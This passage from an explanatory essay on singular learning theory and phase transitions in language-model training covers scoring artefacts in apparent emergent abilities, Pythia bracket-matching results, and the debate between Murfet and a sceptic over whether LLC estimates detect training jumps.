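The opposite mistake is also possible. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many apparent jumps in the abilities of larger models come from the way researchers score them, as Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, recount. For example, a task might count as solved only if the model gets ten tokens in a row right:

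| Probability of each right token | Loss per token | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 90% |

The probability of each token rises steadily, but the score stays near zero and then climbs quickly. When Schaeffer and colleagues replotted published results with continuous measures, most of the jumps became smooth curves, though they accepted that some real jumps might exist. Hong and Hong report a jump in a very small model that wrote text letter by letter, and one of their measures was the number of correctly spelled words. A word is correct only if every letter is right, so the scoring could account for some of that jump too.

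On the bracket task, Pythia-1B's measured accuracy depended heavily on the scoring method. Its most probable next token was the correct closing bracket in about 60% of cases, but 77% of its errors were opening brackets, which were usually also legal at that point. When only the four types of closing bracket were compared, the model ranked the correct one first 86% of the time.

### Murfet and the sceptics

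In 2023, Daniel Murfet wrote that nobody had yet established posterior jumps in networks beyond toy models, but he was reasonably confident they existed. His test, which his group had applied to the toy autoencoder, was to estimate the LLC before and after a training transition and see whether it rose.

Pythia's larger models would pass this test, but a model that improved without sudden changes would pass too. Between steps 2,000 and 90,000, the estimated LLC rises smoothly while training generally lowers the loss, so almost any two well-separated checkpoints would count as evidence of a jump. Showing a jump also requires separate evidence that the two checkpoints are near different solutions.

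In a later online discussion, a sceptic asked why training should break down into transitions at all. The sceptic expected changes to happen constantly throughout the network during the interesting part of training, as in the example with 1,000 skills. Researchers would then need a way to divide the model into parts that each change at a definite time, and it isn't obvious that such a division exists. The sceptic also thought that many S-shaped curves appear simply because a skill needs several components to work together.

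Murfet accepted that this was a fair concern. His answer was to estimate the LLC for one part of a model, or for one kind of data, instead of for the whole. Ji and colleagues' measurements come closest to testing this approach in a large model, and the results are mixed. At the final checkpoint, their LLC estimates for the components ranked them in roughly the same order as the damage from switching each one off, with a correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16.

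During training, changes in a component's total curvature tended to accompany changes in its effect on the output, with a median correlation of 0.51. But a component's curvature correlated almost as well (0.50) with the typical course of all the components' effects, so most of this link is a trend shared across the model. A count of the directions that matter, which is closer to an LLC, was more specific to each component. Its correlation with changes in effect was 0.47 for components outside the bracket-matching mechanism but only 0.09 for those inside it, which is discouraging for using it to detect when a known mechanism grows.

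The sceptic also doubted that developers needed the theory, since they can test a model's abilities at each checkpoint. Murfet replied that some changes barely show in the loss. In 2023, he had used the free energy formula to predict stages in which the LLC falls while the loss stays roughly level, and his group later saw such stages in small transformers. This was a real prediction, although the formula gives no corresponding jump in the posterior. The sceptic agreed that the theory had made some correct and non-trivial predictions, but wanted it to improve forecasts of model behaviour.

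Murfet and his co-authors were still cautious about the link to training in October 2025. Their paper *Compressibility Measures Complexity* says that mature theory explains the trade-off between loss and complexity in Bayesian learning, while the similar patterns in SGD training "remain empirical results".
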